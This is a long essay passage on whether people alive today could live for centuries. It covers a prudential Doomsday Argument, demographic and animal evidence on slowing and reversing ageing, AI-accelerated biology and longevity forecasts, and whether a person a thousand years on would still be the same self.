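The Prudential Doomsday Argument treats the present as a random moment from your life. If it worked, it would be a reason to think all these long lifespans are less likely. It adapts an older argument that humanity is less likely to have many more people to come, because we would then be unusually early among all the people who will ever live.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver used the individual version to attack the older argument. They wrote that if you number the minutes since you first learned that the argument applies to your own lifespan, you should expect to die before you finish reading their article. Bostrom replied in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), that the argument only changes the probabilities you started with. Your chance of dying in the next half-hour is so small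 that it stays small even after a large change. This answers Korb and Oliver, but it is less reassuring about your chance of living for a thousand years, which many people would think small to begin with.

Bostrom also replies that you should count other people's moments as well as your own. Suppose you know that half of all people live for 80 years and half for 1,000. A random moment is 12.5 times as likely to come from a long life as from a short one. But only 8% of the moments in a long life come before the age of 80, compared with all of those in a short life. These effects cancel, so someone under 80 still has an even chance of living for 1,000 years.

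Gustafsson and Kosonen object that nobody knows what proportion of people will live that long. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) examines a similar uncertainty about what fraction of civilisations last, and finds only a mildly pessimistic result for many reasonable starting assumptions. The same method works for people. If every proportion of long-lived people from 0 to 100% is equally likely, you start with a 50% chance of living for 1,000 years, and being young lowers it to 31%. If a long life meant a billion years instead, being young would lower the chance to 6%. Counting only your own moments would lower it to less than one in ten million.

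But this depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody will ever live past 80, and the other 10% is spread evenly over all the proportions. You then start with a 5% chance of living for 1,000 years, and being young lowers it to about 0.7%. For a billion years, it falls to about one in 100 million. These assumptions seem closer to our uncertainty about ageing, since we don't know whether the medicine will work for anyone.

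One way to avoid the conclusion is to accept the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. A version that counts moments instead of observers would favour long lives, which contain more moments, and so cancel the effect of being young. *Universal Doomsday* calls the assumption controversial, and its authors disagree about it. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that the version for moments would support a world of many short lives as strongly as one with fewer long lives, if both contained the same number of moments.

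The answer also depends on whether we should count moments or people. *Forecast for the Next Eon* considers a world in which people become immortal and stop having children. The prediction that few people are still to come would then be correct, even though nobody was dying. So if we count people, an early place in history is compatible with very long lives. The paper argues that it would be unfair to count people the same way before and after they become immortal, and recommends counting moments instead. *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* questions a different assumption, that your present moment leads to a single future of a definite length.

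Someone who accepted the simplest version and counted only her own moments would need much more confidence in anti-ageing medicine. If success meant a life of 770 years, she would have to start out about 46% sure that it would work for her, because taking into account that she is young would lower her estimate to the 8% that Weak Prudential Longtermism requires.

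## Biological evidence and forecasts about very long lives

Medicine could make great progress against ageing without raising life expectancy to anywhere near 1,400 years. Treatments might slow ageing without stopping it, or treatments that reverse it might arrive only after most people who are old today have died.

The table below gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. It assumes that 1.5% of 70-year-olds die each year, about the rate in rich countries, and that death rates double with every eight years of age.

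| What medicine achieves | Years left at age 50 | Years left at age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 35 | 18 |
| Ageing continues at half speed | 56 | 26 |
| Ageing stops where it is | 380 | 67 |
| The body returns to young adulthood and stays there | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Slower ageing would give a 70-year-old only about eight more years. Even if a treatment stopped her ageing, she would still have a 1.5% chance of dying each year. To live for many centuries, she would soon need medicine that reverses ageing.

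### Slowing gains in life expectancy

Population records mostly show what medicine can achieve by preventing and treating diseases, without changing ageing itself. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined death rates since 1990 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest lives. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, an announcement from Olshansky's university, UIC, says that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years. That is about 0.22 years per calendar year. The paper's title calls radical life extension "implausible" this century, but Olshansky and colleagues define it as gains of 0.3 years per year, a far lower threshold than lives of several centuries.

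At current death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys born in these populations would reach 100. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on a longevity news site, also reports the paper's estimates that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5% cut in death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 a 20.3% cut. The eight-year doubling rule gives nearly the same answer for men. Under that rule, a 20% cut would add more than two years for women, so the paper's estimate for women may be too pessimistic. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

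The slowdown also appears when researchers group people by year of birth. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied 23 rich countries. For people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each year of birth. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods instead put the gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years for people born between 1939 and 2000, and no group born in those years is forecast to live to 100 on average. Some of the methods' forecasts were too low when the researchers tested them on earlier generations, but the errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown.

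Most of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from smaller reductions in deaths among the young. In Switzerland, children under five account for 54% of the slowdown and people over 60 for only 5%. Earlier generations gained many years because fewer children died, but rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent.

In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) found that average gains in life expectancy across 450 regions of Western Europe fell by about half between the 1990s and 2019, to 55 days a year for men and 35 for women. If a biological limit were the cause, we would expect the regions with the longest lives to slow down first, but the pattern was closer to the opposite. Men's gains fell from 129 days a year to 59 in the tenth of regions with the shortest lives, and only from 90 to 77 in the tenth with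 the longest. Women's gains in the longest-lived regions fell more, from 60 days a year to 44. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, well before people approach the limits of the human body.

So there is still room for ordinary progress, but it is slow. If life expectancy rose by 77 days a year, adding ten years would take almost half a century.

Other researchers mostly accepted Olshansky's data but disputed what follows from them. Aubrey de Grey, who leads a foundation that works on reversing ageing, objected that the paper shows only that life expectancy won't rise much without breakthroughs against ageing, and gives no reason to think such breakthroughs are implausible. The biologist Steven Austad called the paper a compelling account of the recent past. Olshansky himself describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", and thinks research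 on slowing ageing might break through it.

### Do death rates level off after 105?

Demographers have argued for decades about whether the risk of death keeps rising at extreme ages. If the risk rises steeply enough, it sets a practical limit on how long anyone can live. If it levels off, there is no fixed maximum age, although very few people will survive many years at that level of risk.

*Regularities in human mortality after age 105* (Alvarez, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2021) used more than 13,000 checked records of people who had reached that age. Among French women, the death rate was 0.64 a year at 105 and rose slowly to about 0.8 at 110, with no sign of the steep rise seen at younger ages. (A rate of 0.7 means that about half of people die within the year.) The sample of French women shrank from 8,990 at age 105 to 18 at 113. Italy had 23,548 living centenarians at the start of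 2025, but *Why Some People Live Past 100* puts the number of living Italians aged 110 or over at about 20.

With so few people, a small number of wrong birth dates could create a false plateau. If some 100-year-olds are recorded as 108, they will make 108-year-olds look healthier than they are. Saul Newman argued in 2018 that random errors like this could explain a plateau that other researchers had found among 3,836 Italians. Wachter (2018) replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* that this would require an implausibly high error rate. Wachter also argued that the way Italian officials registered births rules out the kind of error Newman proposed, at least for people over 110, whose birth certificates researchers have collected. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues more broadly against treating the plateau as a law of biology. It cites work in which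 a steadily rising death rate fitted data from Sweden and the Netherlands reasonably well, but data from France and Italy poorly.

Part of the disagreement may come from studying different generations. Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, followed people born between 1840 and 1910 in twelve countries and found that the plateau starts about three months later with each birth year. For the most recent generations it starts after age 108, so death rates will still be rising in data that start at age 105. The evidence is weakest for these generations because some of their members may still be alive.

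Their model also explains how a plateau could arise even if nobody stops ageing. Frail people die first, so the survivors at each age are increasingly robust. Each person's risk of death can keep climbing while the group's average stays level.

Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Human mortality at extreme age*, conclude from French and Italian data that any upper limit on human lifespan below 130 years is implausible. But if half of people die each year after 110, someone aged 110 has only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130. That plateau in the death rate is about a thousand times the rate behind the 1,400-year figure. Whichever side is right about a limit, nobody will live for centuries unless medicine changes the ageing process.

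### Longer lives in worms, flies and mice

Biologists can already extend the lives of animals, most dramatically in a roundworm that normally lives about three weeks. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon's laboratory more than doubled the worm's lifespan with a mutation in a single gene, *daf-2*. In 2008 Srinivas Ayyadevara and colleagues reported that worms with a different mutation in the same hormone pathway lived about ten times as long as normal.

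Similar changes have much smaller effects in longer-lived species. Dwarf mice that lack growth hormone live roughly 50 to 70% longer than ordinary mice. Some people in Ecuador have Laron syndrome, an inherited condition that makes their bodies unresponsive to growth hormone. In 2011 Jaime Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues reported that these people almost never developed cancer or diabetes but did not live noticeably longer than their relatives.

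One likely reason is that worms have an emergency programme that humans lack. When food is scarce, a young worm can enter a dormant state and survive for months. The mutations switch on parts of that programme in adults. Longer-lived animals have also evolved better ways to repair their cells and resist cancer, so a treatment that gives a mouse this protection may add little in a human.

Results in mice can also be misleading because so many laboratory mice die of cancer. *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan* (Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of untreated females and 70% of untreated males had liver tumours by the age of two. A drug that delays tumours can therefore greatly extend a mouse's life. People die of a wider range of causes, and Olshansky compares treating those causes one at a time to Whac-a-Mole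 in which, as people get older, "the more moles come up and the faster they come up".

Gkioni and colleagues tested two drugs that doctors already prescribe. Rapamycin prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, and trametinib treats melanoma. Both block signals that tell cells to grow. The researchers gave them to mice from six months of age, with about 100 to 120 animals of each sex in each group, and measured the change in median lifespan:

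| Treatment | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | +7.2% | +10.2% |
| Rapamycin | +17.4% | +16.6% |
| Both | +34.9% | +27.4% |

Mice on both drugs had fewer tumours and less inflammation, but they did no better on a treadmill, and rapamycin raised their blood sugar.

Based on the death rates that Gkioni and colleagues give, the drug combination cut a female mouse's risk of dying at any given age by about 85%, and a male's by about 73%. Human death rates double with every eight years of age, so if the drugs worked equally well in people, we estimate that they would add about 22 years to a woman's life and 15 to a man's. That would be a major medical advance, but most people would still die by about age 110.

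Drugs often do not carry over this well. *Repurposing effect of cardiovascular-metabolic drug to increase lifespan*, a review of animal studies, found that the diabetes drug metformin extended the lives of the usual laboratory roundworm in every study, but extended rodents' lives in only two of six. It had no effect on the lifespans of two closely related species of worm.

Combining drugs does not always help either. Rapamycin and metformin together lengthened female mice's lives by as much as 26%, but this was not significantly more than the increase from rapamycin alone in earlier experiments. Females given rapamycin with acarbose, another diabetes drug, also did no better than expected from rapamycin alone, according to *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*. These results matter for forecasts of very long lives, which usually assume that each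 new treatment will add to the benefits of the last.

*Rapamycin‐mediated mouse lifespan extension* describes a 2009 experiment in which both male and female mice lived significantly longer even though rapamycin treatment began at 20 months, roughly equivalent to a human age of 60. This is more encouraging for people who are no longer young, but it too is evidence of slower ageing, as the treated mice still grew old and died.

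### Making old cells young again

The best evidence that ageing might be reversible comes from cellular reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that turning on four genes can return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryo, from which it can become any kind of cell. In a living animal this would be disastrous, since a heart cell that reverted to this state would stop doing its job and may form a tumour. In partial reprogramming, researchers turn the genes on only briefly, or leave out the one most closely linked to cancer. They hope this will make cells younger without changing their type.

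In mice with a genetic disease that makes them age very fast, short pulses of all four genes extended median lifespan by 33%, according to the review *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*. The treatment might have extended their lives by counteracting the disease, so experiments on normal mice are more informative about normal aging.

In *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*, Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024) injected normal male mice at 124 weeks, an age they compare to 77 years in humans. The injected viruses carried three of Yamanaka's genes into the mice's cells, and an antibiotic in the mice's water turned the genes on every other week. Untreated mice lived a median of 8.9 more weeks and treated mice 18.5, a 109% increase in remaining lifespan.

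The percentage is large partly because treatment started so late. Measured from birth, median lifespan rose 7%, from about 133 weeks to 142.5. In human terms, a 77-year-old would gain about six years. The treated mice were also less frail, and chemical marks on the DNA in their hearts and livers resembled those of younger animals. The treatment barely reached their brains. Mice returned to youth should have lived about two more years, so the treatment reversed at most a small part of their ageing.

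### Human trials in late 2026

In June 2026, Life Biosciences announced that it had used partial reprogramming to treat a person for the first time. The patient had glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. A virus carries three of the genes into cells at the back of the eye, and they switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline (Ledford 2026, *World-first*). The eye is a relatively safe place to start because side effects there are less likely to be fatal.

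The company reported its first results in October. Three people had received the lowest dose, and two showed early signs of better vision, according to Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026). None had suffered a serious side effect by day 56. The trial will enrol up to 18 people, twelve with glaucoma and six with a condition that suddenly damages the optic nerve, the Chinese outlet DeepTech reports in *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026). DeepTech adds that researchers don't yet know whether the improvements last once patients stop taking doxycycline, or whether they extend to the whole visual field and to reading an eye chart.

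Results on vision tests vary from day to day, so two improvements among three patients could easily be chance. Even a clear success would show only that the treatment helps damaged nerve cells work, not that it makes a person younger. The company's chief scientist says it is not currently attempting whole-body rejuvenation. The ageing researcher Matt Kaeberlein sees great potential in the method but warns that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high".

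Trials of drugs that might slow ageing are further along, but they too measure something other than lifespan. Short courses of drugs related to rapamycin have improved older people's response to flu vaccines and reduced their infections. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on weekly rapamycin or a placebo. Rapamycin made no significant difference to the main outcome, the amount of fat around their internal organs. The designers of TAME, a long-planned trial of metformin, wanted to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record when they developed diseases such as cancer and dementia.

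No trial has shown that any drug slows ageing in humans, let alone reverses it.

### How much AI could speed up biology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for much faster progress in biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than Nobel laureates and can design experiments, direct laboratory work and invent new methods. He argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the field's progress. He adds that small groups of talented people make most of these discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. He thinks that with far more talent, biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

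He includes a doubling of human lifespan, to about 150, in that progress. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, so he considers another doubling in line with the trend. He also mentions turtles that live for 200 years and drugs that greatly extend the lives of rodents. He thinks people who reach 150 might survive long enough for medicine to let them live as long as they want, though he says nobody can guarantee that this is biologically possible.

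The comparison with the twentieth century is the weakest part of this argument. Much of that doubling came from saving children, which rich countries can't do again. To raise life expectancy from 75 to 150 just by preventing deaths, medicine would have to make death rates at every age more than 600 times lower. Slowing ageing to half its normal speed from birth would have about the same effect, but no drug has come close to doing that in mice. Another doubling therefore depends on new discoveries about ageing itself. AI might well make them, but past trends don't predict them.

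Amodei accepts that intelligence can't speed up everything. Cells divide and animals age at their own pace. Testing whether a treatment extends life usually means waiting for the animals to die, which takes up to three years in mice, as Cano Macip and colleagues point out. In people it could take decades. Partial reprogramming took six years to get from a 2020 experiment on mouse eyes to the first human patient, in a treatment for a single organ.

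He replies that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in under a year because they worked so well. This is a good point, and it applies to ageing too. Suppose a treatment halved the death rate of people in their early eighties, about 5% of whom die each year. In a trial with 1,000 people on the treatment and 1,000 on a placebo, about 50 people on the treatment and 100 on the placebo would die within two years, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It would take much longer to learn whether the benefit lasted, or whether the treatment caused cancer ten years later.

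Manufacturing could be an even harder limit. Cano Macip and colleagues gave their mice about 6 × 10¹³ virus particles per kilogram. At that dose, an adult human would need about four quadrillion. Zolgensma, a gene therapy for babies with a muscle-wasting disease, uses a similar virus at a similar dose per kilogram. It launched in 2019 at over $2 million per patient, for patients who weigh a few kilograms. AI might find much cheaper methods, such as a pill with the same effect. If it didn't, treating billions of people could take decades after the science had succeeded.

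AI-assisted biology so far fits both sides of this argument, because design has been fast and testing slow. In 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences announced that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of Yamanaka's proteins. In laboratory dishes, cells with the new versions produced over 50 times as much of the molecules that signal reprogramming as cells with the originals. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it, rentosertib. It chose the molecule in 2021 after about 18 months of work. The drug's trial in 71 patients lasted twelve weeks, but the company did not announce the main results until November 2024. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost a little.

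Faster design will therefore shorten the early stages most. It could also shorten the later ones if better-designed drugs fail less often, since companies now spend much of their time and money on trials of drugs that don't work.

### Escape velocity

A person could live for centuries without a complete cure for ageing if a series of partial treatments each kept her alive until the next. De Grey set out this idea in *Escape Velocity* (2004). Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each year.

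Suppose a woman is 70 in 2026 and can expect to live for 18 more years. In 2036, when she has eight left, a new treatment gives her another 12, for a total of 20. In 2051, when she is 95 and has five left, a better treatment adds 20. She can now expect to live until 2076, when she will be 120, so researchers have another 25 years to develop the next treatment. Between 2026 and 2051, the two treatments added 32 years to her expected lifespan, though neither cured ageing.

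The example also shows how demanding the idea is. Life expectancy at birth in the longest-lived populations has risen by about 0.22 years per year since 1990, so progress would have to become more than four times as fast, and most of the benefit would have to go to people who are already old. Each treatment would also have to add to the benefits of the previous ones, and drug combinations in mice have done this only sometimes. Even a large average gain would not reach everyone, because about one in five 70-year-olds will die within ten years, before the first treatment in the example arrives.

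Escape velocity doesn't guarantee a very long life either. If medicine kept someone permanently in the condition of a typical 70-year-old, her remaining life expectancy would never fall, but she would live only another 67 years on average. To have a good chance of reaching 1,000, she would have to become biologically much younger.

### Forecasts and their record

The best-known optimists expect escape velocity within about ten years. In 2021 de Grey estimated a 50% chance of reaching it by 2036. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said in 2024 that he expected it in the early 2030s.

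De Grey's forecasts are old enough to compare with what has happened since. In 2004 he suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. That person would now be 82, and no existing treatment could make them younger. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, or by about 2036. To his credit, he gave the same date in 2021, but treatments would now have to advance from the first trials in a single organ to the whole body within ten years.

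Sceptics have a better record on average lifespans. In 1990 Olshansky predicted that life expectancy was highly unlikely to exceed 85, and the longest-lived populations have only now reached about that level. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel pointed out that the highest life expectancy of women in any country had risen by three months a year for 160 years, and they saw no sign of a limit. Gains in most rich countries have slowed since then, so people who expected the trend to continue were too optimistic.

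But we can learn little about breakthroughs from this record. Olshansky was right about a period when nobody had a treatment for ageing, and extrapolating from such a period will not predict the arrival of one. Optimists can also fairly point out that de Grey made most of his forecasts before modern AI existed, so his mistakes are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

In 2000 Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150. Both men agree that this would require a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by the middle of this century. Austad remains optimistic and Olshansky doubtful. Austad could win even if only one exceptional person lived that long, so he is claiming much less than de Grey or Kurzweil.

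A difference of a few decades in these dates matters a great deal to people alive today. On the same assumptions as the table at the start of this section, a 50-year-old has about a 96% chance of living until 2036, 81% of living until 2050 and 26% of living until 2070. For a 70-year-old, the chances are about 79%, 30% and less than 0.1%. If Kurzweil is right, most people who are now 70 will live to see escape velocity. If the breakthrough comes in 2050, as Austad thinks it might, most of them will have died, and the survivors, by then 94, will need a treatment that can reverse almost a lifetime of ageing. A treatment that arrived in 2070 would be too late for nearly everyone who is now 70 and for most people who are now 50.

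## Whether the person alive in a thousand years would still be you

Suppose the treatments come in time, and a woman who is 40 today is still alive in 3026. On a person-affecting view, her later centuries matter because they are good for someone who already exists. But if she changes so much that the woman of 3026 is in effect somebody new, those centuries would benefit somebody who doesn't exist yet, and would count for no more than the life of a child born in 2950.

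So her body's survival isn't enough. Whatever makes it rational for her to care about her own future must also connect her to the woman of 3026, and strongly enough that a year of life then counts for nearly as much as a year now.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, in a passage quoted by Big Questions Online, imagines living as long as Methuselah, who dies at 969 in the Bible. Over that life, Kagan forgets growing up in Chicago and gives up philosophy for organic chemistry. At about 300 he starts to lose his compassion, and by 500 he is completely self-absorbed. It is hard to see why a kind man of 40 should make sacrifices for this person, even if they share a body.

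### Brains, memories and streams of consciousness

One answer is that the woman of 3026 is the same person if she has the same brain. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this the Physical Criterion. It requires that enough of the brain survive as the brain of a living person, without being split between two people. The material can change, just as a wooden ship is still the same ship after repairs have gradually replaced every plank. On this view, she would survive a treatment that renewed her brain a few cells at a time, and she would also survive a complete change of character.

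Parfit tests the idea with a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroys his body, and builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. The replica remembers the traveller's breakfast and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Anyone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same brain has to conclude that the traveller died. Parfit thinks being replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has all the traveller's memories, intentions and character.

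If psychology is what matters, a person could live long enough to lose all connectedness (direct links such as memories) to their earlier self while continuity (the overlapping chain of such links) stays unbroken, a problem that is mostly unnoticeable in a short life. Parfit requires each day in the chain to have at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has over a day.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also discuss the phenomenal view, on which what matters is sharing a stream of consciousness. When you listen to music, you experience one note flowing into the next, and a stream is a long chain of such transitions. They think a stream can continue across dreamless sleep. The view doesn't require later parts of the stream to resemble earlier ones, so Kagan at 969 could have everything that matters to Kagan at 40.

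### Methuselah

The philosopher David Lewis imagined a Methuselah whose memory reaches back only 137 years. According to a lecture handout, *Lewis* (2001), he thought of a person as a set of short stages that all have the right mental links to one another, including every stage linked in this way to all the others. Methuselah's stages at ages 100 and 900 lack those links, so they can't belong to one person. His body therefore houses a series of overlapping people, each lasting at most 137 years. If that is right, a woman of 40 could look forward to at most 137 more years, however long her body lasted.

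The usual psychological theory avoids this conclusion by requiring only an unbroken chain of psychological links, as *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines similar beings with everlasting bodies and fading memories. They could call themselves immortal, but he thinks they would do better to use "I" only for the parts of their lives closely linked to the present. They could call the others "earlier selves" or, where no direct links remain, "ancestral selves". He leaves the choice of words to the speaker, but treats how many links hold as a matter of fact. He suggests that connectedness matters more than continuity, though he admits that he hasn't argued enough for this in the case of human lives.

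Someone can accept that Methuselah is a single person and still doubt that the young Methuselah has much at stake in the ninth century of his life. Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, distinguishes what is good for your life as a whole from what you have an interest in now, meaning a stake rather than a feeling. As a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing* explains, your present interest in a future good depends on how strongly you are linked psychologically to yourself at the time it arrives. Dennis McKerlie, another reviewer, points out that Parfit ties concern to these links because he thinks identity consists in them. McMahan thinks identity depends on the same brain staying capable of consciousness. On this view, Methuselah remains himself for all 969 years, even though the young Methuselah has less interest in the later ones.

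McMahan developed the account partly to explain early deaths. A fetus that dies at 28 weeks loses more years of life than a woman who dies at 30, but hardly anyone thinks its death is the greater misfortune. He argues that this is because the fetus has almost no psychological links to the adult it would have become. By the same reasoning, dying at forty just before a cure for ageing arrives is less bad than the number of years lost would imply. This reasoning also lowers the value of saving very young children from malaria relative to preventing a catastrophe that would kill adults too.

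### Putting a number on fading

Gustafsson and Kosonen work out the cost of fading with what they call the Multiplicative View of Continuity Strength. Divide the rest of a life into years, and let *w* be the share of one year's psychology that the next year's self keeps. If *w* is 0.99, the self two years from now keeps 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of today's psychology, and the link to year *n* has a strength of *wⁿ*. Suppose every year is equally good and counts in proportion to its link with the present. An endless life is then worth

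*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*)

good years. That is about 32 if *w* is 0.97 and 99 if *w* is 0.99. Someone who loses just 1% of her psychology each year should therefore value living for ever at less than a century.

The table applies the formula to more realistic lives. For a body that doesn't age, it uses Bostrom's average lifespan of 1,400 years.

| Share kept each year | Value of an endless life | Value of a life averaging 1,400 years | Value of 40 ordinary years | Time for a link to fall by half |
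|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 32 | 32 | 23 | 23 years |
| 99% | 99 | 93 | 33 | 69 years |
| 99.9% | 999 | 590 | 39 | 690 years |
| 100% | No limit | 1,400 | 40 | Never |

If a person's connection to her future self did not fade with time, ending ageing would make her future about 36 times as valuable to her as another forty years of life. If 99% of that connection survived each year, her future would be less than three times as valuable, and at 97%, less than one and a half times.

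It isn't obvious which row describes us, or how to weigh a memory against a character trait. If a woman of 60 shares half of the psychology she had at 20, she has kept about 98.3% a year on average. At that rate, an endless life would be worth 57 years.

Fading works like a yearly discount rate of −ln *w*, similar to the rates in some models of when to launch superintelligence. The rate is 3.05% when *w* is 0.97 and 1.01% when it is 0.99. This rate adds to the mortality hazard, so a life without ageing is worth roughly one divided by their sum, in years. For someone who keeps 99% a year, preventing every accident and infection would raise the value of her future only from 93 years to 99. Halving the rate at which she changes would raise it to about 175.

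In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit defends discounting of this kind. Most people care less about the distant future simply because it is distant. Parfit argues that a person can't be irrational in caring less about it if her reason is that few of her present hopes, loves and ideals will survive that long. His argument shows that she may discount her later centuries, but Gustafsson and Kosonen's formula requires the stronger claim that those centuries are worth less to her.

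One objection is that a rational person should always take the same attitude to well-being that is equally far ahead. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply with the case of someone who knows on Monday that she will lose many memories on Thursday. She can reasonably care a lot on Monday about how Wednesday goes, and care less on Wednesday about how Friday goes, even though each is two days ahead.

The formula is especially damaging to Strong Prudential Longtermism, which here requires the years after the next hundred to be worth 10,000 times as much as the next hundred. In an endless life with constant fading, a fraction *w*¹⁰⁰ of the total value comes after the first century and 1 − *w*¹⁰⁰ comes before, so the condition is

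*w*¹⁰⁰ / (1 − *w*¹⁰⁰) ≥ 10,000.

This means that *w*¹⁰⁰ must be at least 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, so *w* must be at least about 0.999999. A person could lose no more than about one millionth of her psychology each year.

The weak claim requires only that more than half of the value comes after the first century, which is true of an endless life if *w* is above 99.3%. At 99%, the claim fails even for an endless life. Fading also means that anti-ageing medicine must be more likely to succeed for the claim to hold. With Bostrom's death rate and fifty years of ordinary life left, the minimum probability of success is about 4% if nothing fades, 11% if a person loses 0.1% of her psychology a year, and 66% if she loses 0.5%.

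### How later centuries might keep their value

The simplest way to avoid these results is to deny that continuity fades. Parfit shows how to define it without degrees, so that it holds completely if every link in the chain is strong enough and otherwise doesn't hold at all. Year 1,000 then counts as much as next year, provided the woman never changes too much too quickly.

Under this definition, a very small difference can determine whether someone survives. In Parfit's Combined Spectrum case, surgeons replace some of his cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo. They replace a few in the mildest version and all of them in the most extreme, which leaves nothing of him. It is hard to believe that one extra cell somewhere in between makes the difference between life and death. If continuity has no degrees, a thousand-year future could lose all its value because a single year's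 link fell just below the required strength. That is a reason to prefer a relation that weakens gradually, though multiplying the links together isn't the only rule that would do this.

Others think that caring equally about every part of your life needs no support from psychology. *Prudence and Perdurance* discusses the "axiom of prudence", according to which each stage of a person has reason to promote the well-being of every other stage of the same person. Anyone who accepts the axiom and thinks Methuselah is one person has to give his last century full weight. By contrast, Ehring (2021) argues in *What Matters in Survival* that no relation to a future individual gives you a basic reason to care about her as yourself. He allows that you may have indirect reasons, but on his view the argument from prudence has no foundation, however long or short the life.

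A person could also try to preserve part of their present psychology. The formula assumes that old memories disappear as fast as new ones, but Gustafsson and Kosonen measure how strongly a person is linked to their later self by the strongest chain between them, and a single direct link counts as a chain. Suppose a woman loses 1% a year until only a fifth of her present psychology is left, and keeps that fifth for good. Her average life of 1,400 years is then worth about 330 years to her now, compared with 93 if the loss continued. Keeping that small core of memories and commitments would be worth more to her than perfect safety from accidents.

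But her later selves may not want to keep it. Prudential concern is plausibly directed at the future, so the woman of 2900 wants her successors to remember 2900 and has no selfish reason to make them remember 2026. If memory is limited, as it would be in a computer, she may prefer to use the space for something else. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that she might still keep the old memories if she saw forgetting them as evidence that her own successors would forget her. She might also do so out of affection, as people keep letters from their grandparents.

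Later years could also count for more than earlier ones if well-being rises each year by a larger proportion than the links weaken. For someone who keeps 99% of the links each year, well-being would have to grow by just over 1% a year, which would make the thousandth year about 23,000 times as good as the present one. A future with better technology could be far better than the present, but such an increase is hard to imagine for a mind that remains anything like human.

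### Cryonics and uploading

Cryonics makes it a practical question whether survival depends on the brain or on memory. Technicians pump in chemicals that let the brain harden like glass, without the ice crystals that would damage its cells, and store it in liquid nitrogen. Scientists disagree about whether anyone could ever revive such a brain. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that if a revived patient had lost her memories, she would have survived on the view that the brain is what matters but probably not on the psychological view. They cite researchers who claim to have preserved long-term memories in frozen worms, though a worm's memory is far simpler than a person's. Successful storage would at least stop memories from fading, since a frozen brain forms no new ones to crowd out the old. A person might therefore lose less of what matters during two centuries in storage than during two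 centuries awake.

The most basic doubt about uploading is whether anyone would be there to benefit. A simulation might talk and plan exactly as you do and feel nothing. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that if well-being consists of pleasant experiences, an unconscious simulation would have no well-being and would be worth nothing to you in itself. They leave open whether simulations would be conscious. Asking the simulation wouldn't settle the question, because a good copy of you would claim to be conscious either way.

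How much this doubt matters depends on how quickly a person fades into someone else. Suppose a woman with 1,400 years ahead of her could replace her brain with a simulation that would last a million years on average. If she doesn't fade at all, the upload has the higher expected value even if there is only a 0.15% chance that it would be conscious. If she keeps 99% of herself each year, the extra lifespan is worth only about six years to her, so she should refuse unless she is at least 94% sure that the upload would be conscious.

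Even a conscious simulation might not be her. Anyone who thinks the brain is what matters will regard a scan that destroys it as death. On the phenomenal view, an abrupt scan may end the stream of consciousness. But Gustafsson and Kosonen report philosopher Barry Dainton's suggestion that a gradual change could preserve it. Surgeons would replace parts of the brain one after another with silicon parts that do the same job, while the patient's experience continued. This assumes that silicon can support experience.

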